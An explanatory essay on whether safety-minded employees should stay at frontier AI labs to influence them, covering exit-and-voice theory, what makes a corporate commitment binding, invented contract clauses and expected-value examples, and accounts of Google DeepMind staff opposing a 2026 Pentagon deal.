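# Whether safety-minded staff should stay inside AI companies, and whether their influence produces binding commitments

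## What the dispute is about, and what makes a commitment binding

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many people who work at them think that advanced AI could do very serious harm, and some took the job hoping to make the technology safer from within. Sooner or later the company makes a decision that such a person thinks is wrong, such as releasing a model before testers have finished or selling to a customer it should have turned away. The dispute is about whether that person should stay to influence the next decision or leave.

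Safety-minded staff who stay usually argue that staying lets them take part in the decisions they want to influence, or at least advise the people who make them. Critics answer that this achieves little when a company's stated limits come under real pressure. They now cite the Pentagon's 2026 demand that AI companies accept "all lawful use" of their models, meaning any use the customer considers legal, with no further limits from the supplier. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "influence" and "commitment" can each mean several things.

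### Who the insiders are

An insider, in this dispute, is an employee, executive or board member of a frontier lab who wants to change its decisions on safety or ethical grounds. Any insider can leave, but their other options depend heavily on their job. Researchers can argue in meetings and on internal channels, sign petitions, and decline to work on a project. Policy staff draft usage rules and contract language for decision-makers, though someone above them can strike out any line. Executives control people and money, and can refuse approval where the company's procedures require it. Board members can vote, sometimes to dismiss the chief executive, but they depend on management for most of what they know.

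Researchers have more leverage than their place in the hierarchy suggests. In *Researchers United* (Brookings, early 2025), a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade attributes this to scarcity. An AI technologist had told him that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but few people could improve on the best models, and standout researchers received packages of $5 million a year or more. Lab staff had used this leverage to resist military contracts, ask the US securities regulator to investigate their own employer, and demand protection for whistleblowers. After one board dismissed its chief executive, employees got him reinstated by threatening to leave en masse.

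In that last case, staff without a formal vote prevailed over the people who had one, but they obtained the return of a chief executive, which is not a safety measure. Employees who are hard to replace can use this kind of leverage for any cause that enough of them share, but they have to act together. The Brookings essay concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, since leaders control training budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and others will replace those who resign. Its author is an investor who relied largely on private conversations, so his claim that lab staff may be the most powerful workforce in modern history is best read as an informed opinion.

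### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for the choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or press for improvement, which he called voice and which covers anything from grumbling to organised protest. Loyalty is the attachment that leads some people to stay and complain when they could easily leave.

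Staff who raise objections have more influence when managers know they might leave. Suppose the head of a testing team asks for two more weeks before a release. If managers are sure she will stay whatever they decide, they can hear her out and refuse without losing anything. If they think she will resign and take half the team with her, refusing means losing those people. That prospect will change their minds only if they need her more than they need the release date, and if she would lose little enough by leaving that they believe she would do it.

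Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was a public school in decline. The parents who care most about quality, and who could say exactly what had gone wrong, are the first to move their children to private schools. The school loses its best critics and, because it has little money at stake, carries on as before. A lab whose most safety-minded staff resign one at a time could end up in the same state. But exit can also strengthen voice. In a 1993 article, Hirschman acknowledged that the flight of East Germans in 1989 had led those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. A researcher can also use both exit and voice by resigning and publishing her reasons.

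In a later essay, Hirschman (1980) judged his defence of voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* too timid. He observed that customers stop buying a food if they dislike its taste but protest if it is a health hazard, and that drivers switch cars over looks but complain about safety defects. His explanation was that working for a public cause can be rewarding in itself, so the effort of speaking up no longer counts as a burden. He found the same pattern among American universities around 1970, when students and faculty objected to the conduct of companies whose shares the universities held. The universities generally kept the shares and pressed management to change. *The Ethical Investor*, a book that grew out of the debate at Yale, advised selling only after other attempts had failed and warned against "illusions about moral purity".

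Many safety-minded employees make a similar argument. But unlike a shareholder, an employee usually has no vote, and her work helps the company do the thing she objects to. As part of his explanation, Hirschman wrote that taking part in a movement for a policy is "the next best thing to having that policy". If so, an insider may find arguing satisfying enough to continue long after it has stopped changing anything.

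Hirschman also withdrew his earlier assumption that people lose nothing by leaving unless they are loyal. When a firm has spent time and money teaching a specialised supplier what it needs, both lose if they part, so both have a reason to talk. A researcher who knows one lab's systems well is in a similar position, and she has more to lose if she receives shares only after staying for several years. Employment also differs from the consumer markets Hirschman described because a manager has authority over the person complaining and may treat the complaint as disloyalty. Loyal employees sometimes keep quiet for that reason, contrary to what the original theory suggests.

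### Three tests and a ladder

An insider who persuades a company may win an arrangement that binds it or one that relies on trusting its leaders. According to the research scientist Alex Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told his biographer that he had at first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless". He decided instead to put his energy into building trust, so that he would be at the table when a safety issue came up. Unlike a trustless arrangement, trust works only as long as the people in charge and their intentions stay the same.

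A commitment is binding if it is trustless or close to it, meaning that someone other than the promiser can enforce it, or that the promiser cannot drop it alone and at will. Three tests show how far a promise meets that standard.

- Who can enforce it?
- Who can change it?
- What follows if someone breaks it?

The table applies them to one promise by an invented lab, Larkfield, that its models will not select weapons targets unless a person approves each one. Each row gives much the same promise in a different form.

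| Form of the promise | Invented example | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private assurance | The chief executive gives a worried researcher his word over lunch | Nobody | The chief executive, silently | The researcher feels betrayed and may quit |
| Published principle | Larkfield puts the promise on its website | Nobody directly; staff and journalists can protest | Management, by editing the page | Bad publicity |
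| Company safety framework | Larkfield's policy requires a human-approval lock on any model that passes a test of targeting skill | Larkfield's own safety committee | Larkfield, by its own procedure | An internal review, perhaps a late release |
| Contract term | A defence ministry agrees not to use the model for targeting without human approval | Larkfield, by suspending service or suing | Larkfield and the ministry together | Suspension, termination or damages |
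| Governing body with a veto | An outside trust must approve every military sale | The trust, by withholding approval | Whoever can amend the charter or replace the trustees | The sale has no valid approval, and a court may block it |
| Statute | Parliament bans the supply of AI that selects targets without human approval | A regulator, prosecutors and the courts | Parliament | Fines, court orders or prosecution |

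Under the definition above, the contract term is the first of these commitments that is binding. Larkfield can release itself from the safety framework, and from everything before it, on its own. A published principle is still worth more than a private assurance, because a company has to abandon it in front of its staff and customers. Some regulators can also pursue a firm whose public statements mislead people, though a firm that openly announces a change of policy hasn't misled anyone.

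The binding forms of commitment also have weaknesses. A use restriction in a sales contract binds the customer, in this case the ministry, rather than Larkfield. Larkfield has the right to object to a breach, but it can waive that right or agree to an amendment next year. The researcher who fought for the restriction is not a party to the contract and would normally have no standing to enforce it, and neither would the public. The restriction therefore gives her less than a direct promise from Larkfield would.

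If Larkfield's management can replace the trustees or dissolve the trust, it can escape the veto when it matters. Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, has this in mind when he asks for review bodies "that cannot be quietly dissolved", alongside binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. A statute is the hardest kind of commitment for a company to escape, but a legislature can exempt the armed forces, and prosecutors can decline to act. This problem is worse when the government buys the model, because it also employs the officials who would have to enforce the ban.

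A promise's place in the table shows how hard it is to drop, not how much it requires. A binding law may require only an annual report, while a company's voluntary framework may call for costly safeguards that the company does apply. The forms can also combine. If a statute required every lab to follow its own published framework, a regulator could then enforce what had been a voluntary text.

### What one word changes in a contract

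Contract terms need the closest reading, because two clauses that look alike can differ completely under the three tests. Take this invented pair.

*Clause A.* The model should not be used for selecting targets without human approval.

*Clause B.* The customer shall not use the model to select targets without human approval, and the supplier may suspend service if the customer breaches this clause.

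In US government purchasing, the main rulebook for federal contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, defines both "shall" and "should". "Shall" denotes the imperative, while "should" means an expected course of action, to be followed "unless inappropriate for a particular circumstance". Contracts can adopt these meanings by reference, as the Regulation's *Definitions of Words and Terms* provides. Some defence agreements fall outside the Regulation, and any contract may define its words differently, so the verb alone does not always determine whether a term is binding.

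Suppose an officer in the field uses the model to pick targets without anyone approving them, because communications have failed and time is short. Under Clause A, the customer can reply that human approval was inappropriate in the circumstances. The clause names nobody else to judge that claim and specifies nothing the supplier can do if it disagrees. It is non-binding because it states an expectation without giving anyone the right to stop or punish a departure from it. Under Clause B, the same act is a breach, and the supplier can switch off the service without first winning a lawsuit.

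The second half of Clause B matters as much as the verb. With "shall not" alone, the supplier would have to rely on the ordinary remedies for breach of contract, which are slow and may bring it money long after the breach. Even the full clause has two gaps. First, the supplier must find out about the breach, which could be difficult on a classified network that its staff cannot see. Second, "may suspend" gives the supplier a right to suspend but no duty to do so. Larkfield's management would decide whether to cut off a large military customer, so the insider who won the clause would have to argue the case again when it was needed.

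### Three questions that people run together

The first question is the factual one of whether insiders have influence, meaning that the company decides differently because they are there. This is hard to establish from outside because the discussions are private and no one can observe the same company without those people. A researcher who persuades Larkfield to delay a release by a month has had influence but may leave no trace of it.

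Whether the influence produces binding terms is a separate question, and usually an easier one to answer, because anyone who can read the contract, charter or statute can apply the three tests. Some of the most important contracts are secret, however. Insiders can have influence without producing binding terms, as with Larkfield's delayed release, which bound nobody to anything. Binding terms can also arise without insiders' influence. For example, a parliament might ban autonomous targeting after a public scandal in which no insider played any part.

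Turner treats the lack of binding commitments as a reason to doubt the case for staying. To colleagues who stay in order to steer, he replies "What steering?" He argues that if insiders could not secure one binding provision where the company's red line (a use or action it has said in advance it will not accept) was clearest, it is hard to see when they would. The absence of binding terms is evidence that insiders had little influence, because strong influence should show in a contract, but it is not proof. Turner himself allows that Hassabis's presence may have "averted something worse", and the final text would not show that kind of influence.

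The remaining question is whether it is right to stay even if no binding terms result. This is an ethical question, so two employees could agree on every fact of the company's record but answer it differently. An engineer who protects Larkfield's models from theft may have no say over military sales and no hope of getting one, but she might reasonably think her work reduces the danger more than anything she could do elsewhere. A colleague with far more influence might still resign because he believes some work is wrong to take part in, whatever he could achieve by staying.

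## The case for staying

Demis Hassabis tried and failed to win semi-independent status within Google for DeepMind, the company he co-founded, and then gave up on arrangements that don't rely on trust. He explained his reasons to Sebastian Mallaby, who talked with him for more than thirty hours for the biography *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes his explanation at length.

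Hassabis had come to distrust guarantees such as safety charters and governance boards. He thought a charter has to set limits years before anyone knows what the technology will do, so "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places", and that a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He decided to try "leaning into Google rather than leaning out", which would give him a say in decisions. He meant to earn the trust of people at Google by getting to know them and sharing successes with them. Hassabis describes the change as growing up from an idealist into a realist.

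Hassabis's objection to charters has force. If Larkfield, the invented lab, had written one ten years ago, it might have banned work on weapons but not covered a chatbot that helps an amateur make a pathogen. Larkfield could make the charter easy to amend, but then it would bind the company less. His objection to boards is weaker because it applies to him as well. Turner replies that an insider faces the same pressure in a crisis as a board, with no transparency and with shares, friendships and a self-image that all depend on the company. Hassabis gives a reason to expect guarantees to fail, but no reason to expect a trusted person to resist pressure better than a board would. He also turned to trust only after Google had refused him independence, so he may have settled for it because he couldn't get what he wanted.

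### What someone inside can do

Some safety work is much easier with access to the models. Researchers who study why a model misbehaves need the newest systems, a lot of computing power and colleagues who know how the company built them. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends such research, along with jobs protecting models from theft. People in these jobs can reduce the danger without having to persuade management, even at a company that is making things worse overall.

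Safety researchers have to get their methods adopted. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of very capable AI at Google DeepMind, argued that carrying out safety work within a frontier lab's competing constraints is harder than working out what to do. If he is right, a safeguard invented at a university can't protect anyone until someone inside a lab fits it into a product.

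An insider may also hear of a decision before it is final. Outsiders usually learn of a sale or a release when the company announces it, and by then reversing it means breaking a contract or letting customers down. A tester at Larkfield who finds out in March about a release planned for June has three months to run another experiment and look for allies. Not all employees hear early, though. When Turner first warned colleagues about Google's talks with the Pentagon, he was relying on press reports.

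Policy staff can write a rule early, when managers may accept a limit that they would resist once a large customer had asked for the opposite. Other companies can also copy a good draft. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, which set out the safeguards it would apply as its models grew more capable, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within about a year. If so, a handful of drafters influenced three companies, though each company could still rewrite its own framework.

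Hassabis's argument depends most on what happens in a crisis. When a decision is urgent, managers turn to people whose judgement they already trust, and that trust takes time to earn. 80,000 Hours advises staff to spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. But an insider who saves her credibility for a crisis will let smaller problems pass, and she may never decide that the crisis has come.

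When a safety-minded insider leaves, someone else will usually take the job, and the replacement may care less about safety. 80,000 Hours rejects a similar argument, that doing harmful work causes no damage because another applicant would have done it anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the runner-up, so she will do more harm if the work is harmful. The same reasoning favours staying in a job that reduces danger, especially where few colleagues share the concern. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, argues in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even ten thoughtful staff could substantially reduce the risk from a company that otherwise talks about the problem without acting on it.

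An insider's knowledge may also be useful after she leaves. Government bodies that test AI models need people who know how companies build them, and the public needs people who can explain the dangers. Turner recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI scientist and Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could warn about AI without considering the effect on the company. However, 80,000 Hours notes that until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. A government or an independent testing body may also hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company it has to judge.

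### The advice of 80,000 Hours

Drawing on three surveys of people it considers knowledgeable, 80,000 Hours thinks that some safety, security and governance jobs at frontier AI companies are among the most useful anywhere. But it thinks most staff, whether they train larger models or work in marketing or human resources, mainly help the company succeed and so bring very powerful AI closer, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. It advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders and structures enough to want it to succeed.

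The organisation recommends some of these jobs mainly for the work itself, and gives little weight to the chance to influence the company from inside. It advises that wanting to change a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", though it can be a bonus for someone who has another way to do good. It expects that complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often make no difference and could backfire.

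It also warns that the job may change the person. Colleagues who believe in the company can gradually persuade a newcomer that the risks are smaller than she thought, without giving her a good argument. High pay and waiting for shares to vest make it harder to leave. It therefore urges staff to keep friends and savings outside the company and to be ready to quit.

80,000 Hours first published its review in June 2023 and rewrote much of it in August 2024, after events that had made it more worried about these jobs. One was the staff revolt that brought back OpenAI's dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, who then replaced the board. Several senior safety staff had also resigned from OpenAI, reportedly in part because their team never received the share of computing power the company had publicly promised it. 80,000 Hours now advises judging a company by costly actions, such as large expenditures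 and corporate deals, as well as by its statements. It still recommended some jobs at frontier labs in the 2024 version, but it has not substantially revised the review since, so its assessment predates the Pentagon's demand.

### Joining while granting the objections

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he accepts much of the critics' case. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, after almost seven years there, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

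He joined anyway, partly because he thinks the world is better off with Anthropic in it. A company at the frontier can study alarming behaviour in its own models and publish the results, set an example for its rivals, and support regulation with unusual credibility. He expects these benefits to outweigh the harm of Anthropic's contribution to the race between companies, but he is not certain. He is also "wary of impact stories" in which Anthropic does these things at significant cost to its commercial success. This reservation matters to the wider dispute because the Pentagon's demand made it expensive for a company to keep its limits.

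Carlsmith thinks working at Anthropic could still be right even if the company did more harm than good. A new employee should assume that she will strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, unless she has a specific reason to think her own work will do the opposite. He thinks some people he knows at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic have such a reason. He admits that he is relying on a fairly strong intuition and has not fully worked through the ethics. One reader complained that his essay amounts to "a full justification for not working at Anthropic", but an industry can be as dangerous as Carlsmith believes and still contain the job in which he would do the most good.

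In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why someone whose work could bear on a model's safety should own shares in the company selling it. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep the question open, partly because he could give money away and partly for his family and his own freedom.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that there are now many more ways to do useful work on AI safety. He says this work used to require mostly gifted theorists or policy specialists, but now "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them". His point is about safety work in general, so it does not by itself show that people should do that work inside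 a frontier lab.

Another of Karnofsky's answers, quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, gives a stronger reason to want careful people inside. Asked what level of capability should make Anthropic halt, he replied, speaking only for himself, that no such threshold would decide it. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause would achieve, since other companies might stop too or might laugh and carry on. Like Hassabis, he doubts that anyone can write the rule in advance, so a great deal depends on who takes part in the decision. Without a rule, outsiders also have no agreed standard for judging the decision afterwards.

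These advocates are not independent of one another. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses its ties to Karnofsky. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, though these ties don't make their arguments wrong.

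### A worked example

An expected-value calculation multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability. All the numbers here are invented, but the calculation can still show what a decision to stay depends on.

Suppose a safety researcher at Larkfield expects the company to face one major decision, about whether to release a model with worrying test results. Releasing it would add one percentage point to the chance of a global catastrophe. If she stays, she has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the release. Staying therefore reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/200 × 1/100, or 5 in 100,000.

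Her work also makes Larkfield's models more useful, which speeds up AI development. Suppose it brings very powerful AI forward by half a day, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Half a day is a sixtieth of a month, so she adds 1/60 × 1/1,000, or about 1.7 in 100,000, to that chance. On these figures, she prevents about three times as much harm as she causes. The table shows how this result depends on her chance of changing the decision, with the other figures held fixed.

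| Her chance of changing the decision | Risk she removes, per 100,000 | Risk she adds, per 100,000 | Better choice on these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 1.7 | Stay |
| 1 in 600 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Neither |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1.7 | Leave |

The answer depends on her estimate of her influence, and she has very little to base it on. She can roughly estimate her contribution to speed. If Larkfield's 1,800 technical staff together bring powerful AI forward by six months, that is a tenth of a day each, so an estimate of half a day would make her five times as important as the average employee. She can't check her influence this way, because decisions of this size are rare and she couldn't tell from experience whether her chance of influencing one was 1 in 200 or 1 in 1,000. She also has a motive to believe the higher figure, since it would justify keeping her job.

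The harm from lost time is also uncertain. Someone who thinks each lost month adds one percentage point to the danger would put the harm from her staying at 17 in 100,000, and would tell her to leave even if her chance were 1 in 200.

The calculation so far leaves out her own research. If that research lowers the risk by 2 in 100,000 whatever management decides, it already outweighs the speed-up, and she could justify staying even with no influence. Both the harm and the benefit of her staying also depend on who would replace her. If Larkfield would hire an equally productive engineer with no interest in safety, the speed-up would happen without her, and she would add almost no risk by staying. Nothing would be lost if she left and an equally able and worried colleague took over. She also has to compare the total with what she could do elsewhere, which Carlsmith names as the most likely reason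 he would leave Anthropic.

### Harms that leave no trace

Turner argues that if Hassabis's seat were worth what he claims, "you'd expect more to show for it". The best reply is that companies don't announce when a lawyer removes a clause from a draft or a manager drops a product, and they may give another reason when they change course.

In February 2026, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg News, whose report Turner quotes, saw records indicating that an internal ethics review had come first. Without those records, outsiders would have had little reason to connect the withdrawal with ethics. Turner takes the episode as a sign that Google's review sometimes has real power over the company's decisions. The records do not establish that the review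 caused the withdrawal, or that Google would have gone ahead if different people had been working there.

Shah would question the demand for binding results. In his interview with Wiblin, he urged people who work on AI safety to stop seeking commitments and put their effort into expert oversight and practical research. Even without a commitment, outsiders can judge much of that work by whether the safeguards function. His advice helps less with a military contract, where insiders and management disagree about the terms themselves.

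Invisible successes are hard to cite as evidence because an insider who has prevented ten disasters looks the same from outside as one who has prevented none. But some records could distinguish them. Dated drafts of a contract might show that a restriction appeared the week after an employee objected to its absence. Those drafts could come out in a lawsuit, or the company could let an independent auditor read them in confidence. Testimony from people who lost arguments to the safety team would be especially useful, since a sales manager who complains that the team made him lose a deal has no reason to flatter it.

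Insiders could also gather evidence of their influence. Before an important decision, a researcher could write down what she expects the company to do if she says nothing and what she will ask for instead, and leave the note with someone outside, as far as her duty of confidentiality allows. A series of these notes would show how often the company did what she asked, though it might have made some of those decisions without her. If a lab shortens its safety testing soon after its most cautious staff leave, they were probably also preventing the cut while they were there, unless they left because the company had already decided to make it.

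## The case against staying

Critics of staying think that unseen successes should not excuse a public failure. They raise several separate objections, and an insider who can answer one may have no answer to another. She may have no influence when it matters, or have some and never use it. The job may change what she believes and what she is willing to say. Her work may also help the company regardless of how much influence she has.

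### "What steering?"

In April 2026, Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's Gemini AI models on classified work for any lawful purpose. The employees who objected did not get one binding provision. Turner has this deal in mind when he asks "What steering?", and he doubts that they will ever face a clearer test.

One answer is that insiders may still succeed when the company has less to lose. The government had just punished Anthropic for refusing the same demand it made of Google, so even a clear red line was hard for Google to hold. An insider could fail there and still win an extra month of testing for the next model. But this answer concedes that insiders may fail when the company has a lot to lose, which is likely to be the case in the decisions that worry people most about advanced AI. Hassabis wanted his seat at the table for the moments when a safety issue comes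 up, and those decisions are among them.

Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the contract terms he drafted. Insiders could therefore have succeeded only by getting Google to turn down the contract, which he thinks the company could have done.

How much the failure should count against insiders depends on how likely they were to succeed if they had influence. To use invented figures, suppose an observer initially thinks Google's insiders were equally likely to have had real influence or none, and that there was a 5% chance of a binding term appearing even if they had none.

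| Chance that influential insiders would have won a binding term | Probability that they had influence, after seeing no such term |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49% |
| 40% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% |

Turner's rhetorical question is persuasive only if the truth is near the bottom row. Someone who thinks government pressure would have defeated almost anyone learns very little from the deal.

Turner also draws a second conclusion from the missing terms, one in tension with the first. He guesses that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat from someone so hard to replace would have produced at least some binding provisions. If he is right, nobody used the strongest leverage available, so the deal can't show that it would have failed. The episode then counts only against insiders who stay without ever risking anything.

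Influence may also work more slowly. A person quoted in a *Fortune* article about the union vote at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026) doubts that staff leverage has ever been very direct. In this person's account, staff point out a problem and make a controversial project more trouble for the company until it no longer thinks the project worthwhile. There is some evidence that staff have caused such trouble. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because several of its researchers had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case. The researchers' action created some difficulty for Google, but not enough to prevent it and the Pentagon from signing a deal.

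A reader of Turner's essay suggested another hidden form of steering, in which a company agrees to a government's demand and then complies slowly and badly. Nobody could announce such a policy, so outsiders would see only the agreement. Turner replied that Google had promised to adapt its safety settings to the military's needs and that he could not think of anyone in its chain of command who would stall.

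Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until he resigned in October 2026, independently reached Turner's conclusion about the value of Hassabis's seat. His essay is titled "Trust is not Governance". Employees who trust their leaders expect them to behave well, whereas governance gives someone the means to find out whether they did and to stop them if they didn't. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer (*Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*) that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in, and had urged employees to trust them to make the right call. Those employees had no recourse when the managers turned out to be wrong, and they learned of the deal from news stories.

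Kirsch has since told the BBC that Google seems to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. This strengthens the objection against people who hope to influence decisions later. Once a supplier accepts "all lawful use", the customer decides on each particular use. Turner doesn't expect officials to call Google and report that Gemini helped them bomb someone, so an executive with strong ethical views would never learn of the uses that might make him object. Insiders can influence only the decisions that Google still makes. Those presumably include whether to supply newer models or renew the contract, so insiders could still have a reason to wait.

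Turner also argues that staying can make safety-minded people's pledges less credible. In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and other senior staff signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody else can enforce a personal pledge, so it only has force if people believe the signer. According to Turner, a signer who stays while the company sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons teaches everyone he deals with that safety-minded people won't act even when their clearest limit is crossed. People then believe each later promise less, and eventually not at all. This probably hurts colleagues' credibility too, because a manager who has watched several pledges lapse will be slower to believe the one person who really would resign.

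Turner sees three honest options for a signer in this position. The signer can explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, say plainly that he no longer holds to it and why, or quit.

A signer who takes the first option could argue that selling AI without forbidding its use in autonomous weapons is different from supporting those weapons. Turner anticipates this and replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". The pledge is vague enough to allow either reading. On the broadest reading, a company that sold the armed forces ordinary office software would be in breach if a weapons team used it, and few signers can have meant that. But this defence protects a signer's credibility only if he makes it in public, and Turner objects mainly to the signers' silence.

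Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a company. Turner credits him with honouring his pledge but notes that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon deal. Leaving may have satisfied Dean's own conscience, but it does little to make the next pledge credible. He says he left for the fun and freedom of a start-up, so his departure doesn't show employers that a bad contract can drive staff away.

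### Saving influence for later

Some insiders have influence but keep deciding that now is not the time to use it. James C. Thomson watched American officials do this during the Vietnam War. He worked at the State Department from 1961 to 1964 and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave an award to the article he wrote afterwards.

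*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes an "effectiveness" trap that kept officials quiet. An official's most valuable asset was his effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections, and the most damaging thing colleagues could whisper about him was that he was losing it. To protect it, he gave way on the present issue so that he could be effective on later ones, but he could use the same reasoning again when those arose. Even senior men with money and a secure place in history kept quiet, so worry about a career can't be the whole explanation. The trap also discouraged resignation, because an official who left would lose even his small chance of preventing something bad.

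Officials who did speak up faced what Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, an undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and occasionally asked him to make his case. This let Ball feel that he had fought for the right side and his colleagues feel that they had given it a full hearing, while the war kept growing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he drew a good deal of dignity from being his own boss's "favorite dove".

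This could happen to a safety researcher at Larkfield, the invented lab, without anyone intending it. Managers could invite her to every release meeting, listen respectfully and then release on schedule. Her attendance would look like proof of influence, even though it hadn't delayed any release.

Turner's account also closely parallels Thomson's. At a dinner in January 1965, Thomson took aside one of the most senior figures in the administration and told him he was worried about plans to bomb North Vietnam. The man told him not to worry, because a neutral government would come to power in Saigon and ask the Americans to leave before any such plan took effect. In March 2026, senior managers told Turner not to worry because Google's leadership cared about the same issues and would not sign. Both reassurances were probably sincere, and they gave Thomson and Turner a reason to wait, though neither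 man was convinced.

The comparison has limits. Thomson thought Washington officials were reluctant to resign partly because they had nowhere to go, whereas a British minister who resigns can return to the back benches of Parliament and keep arguing. AI researchers can move to universities, non-profits or rival companies, so they should find it easier to leave. Many of them also do technical work that is useful whichever way a decision goes, while Ball had only his advice to offer. Thomson was also explaining a single disaster from memory. He could not say how often patience had worked in less prominent cases, and he concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

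Staff who stay can find it hard to tell at the time whether they are being patient or giving up. Suppose a researcher at Larkfield has a 10% chance of stopping a bad decision today, and a 20% chance of stopping an equally bad one next year if she keeps quiet now and builds up goodwill. Suppose she can take a stand only once. Waiting doubles her chance of success if she is certain to speak next year. But if she is more likely than not to find a reason to wait again, she should speak now.

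An insider's influence can also shrink while she waits to use it. The AI newsletter Obsolete published an article titled *AI worker power is near its peak*. Whether or not the article is right about the timing, a company that can automate more of its researchers' work will need them less. An insider who saves her influence for the most dangerous systems may have the least of it when those systems arrive.

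Turner offers outsiders a way to test the claim that someone is staying quiet to save political capital. He had asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit whose steering committee the AI scientist Stuart Russell chairs, to support Anthropic publicly, and it never did. A wish to save political capital might explain that, but it doesn't explain why, by his account, nobody answered his request for private introductions to decision-makers at Google, which would have used almost none of it. The same test works on an insider. If she won't sign a public letter but quietly corrects a colleague's draft and passes a warning upwards, she may well be saving her political capital. If she doesn't do small things like these either, that probably isn't why she stays quiet.

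The habit also affects people who act. Employees who petitioned Dean for red lines on military AI asked only for limits on surveillance of Americans because they thought a smaller request was more likely to succeed. Many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone. Turner, who wrote the petition, regrets the smaller request because he thinks they gave away part of what they wanted before negotiations began.

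### What the job does to the person

A long stay can also wear down an insider's convictions. Besides the shares, friendships and self-image that Turner mentions, Thomson points to the stake people develop in decisions they have taken part in. That stake grows with each further decision, so an insider who changes her mind in her fifth year has to admit that she was wrong in the previous four.

Some critics, including Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argue that a job at a lab changes people who took it for the sake of safety. When Turner joined DeepMind, a friend tried to guard against this by offering to think very badly of him if he ever did anything selfish because of his Google shares. A reader of his essay thought that paying DeepMind's staff in Google stock sets their interests against the organisation's stated mission.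 The stock gives staff a reason to want Google to prosper, but that doesn't show that money shaped any particular opinion.

A job also restricts what people say. Turner didn't speak to journalists during his internal campaign, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from inside. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, said staff feared retaliation and felt watched. She spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract, according to IBTimes UK. Google denied that employees lack safe ways to raise concerns and pointed to its reporting channels and rules against retaliation.

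OpenAI restricted what staff could say even after they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit papers contained a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that signers could not reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days the company dropped the clause from its standard papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Former staff still had to protect confidential information.

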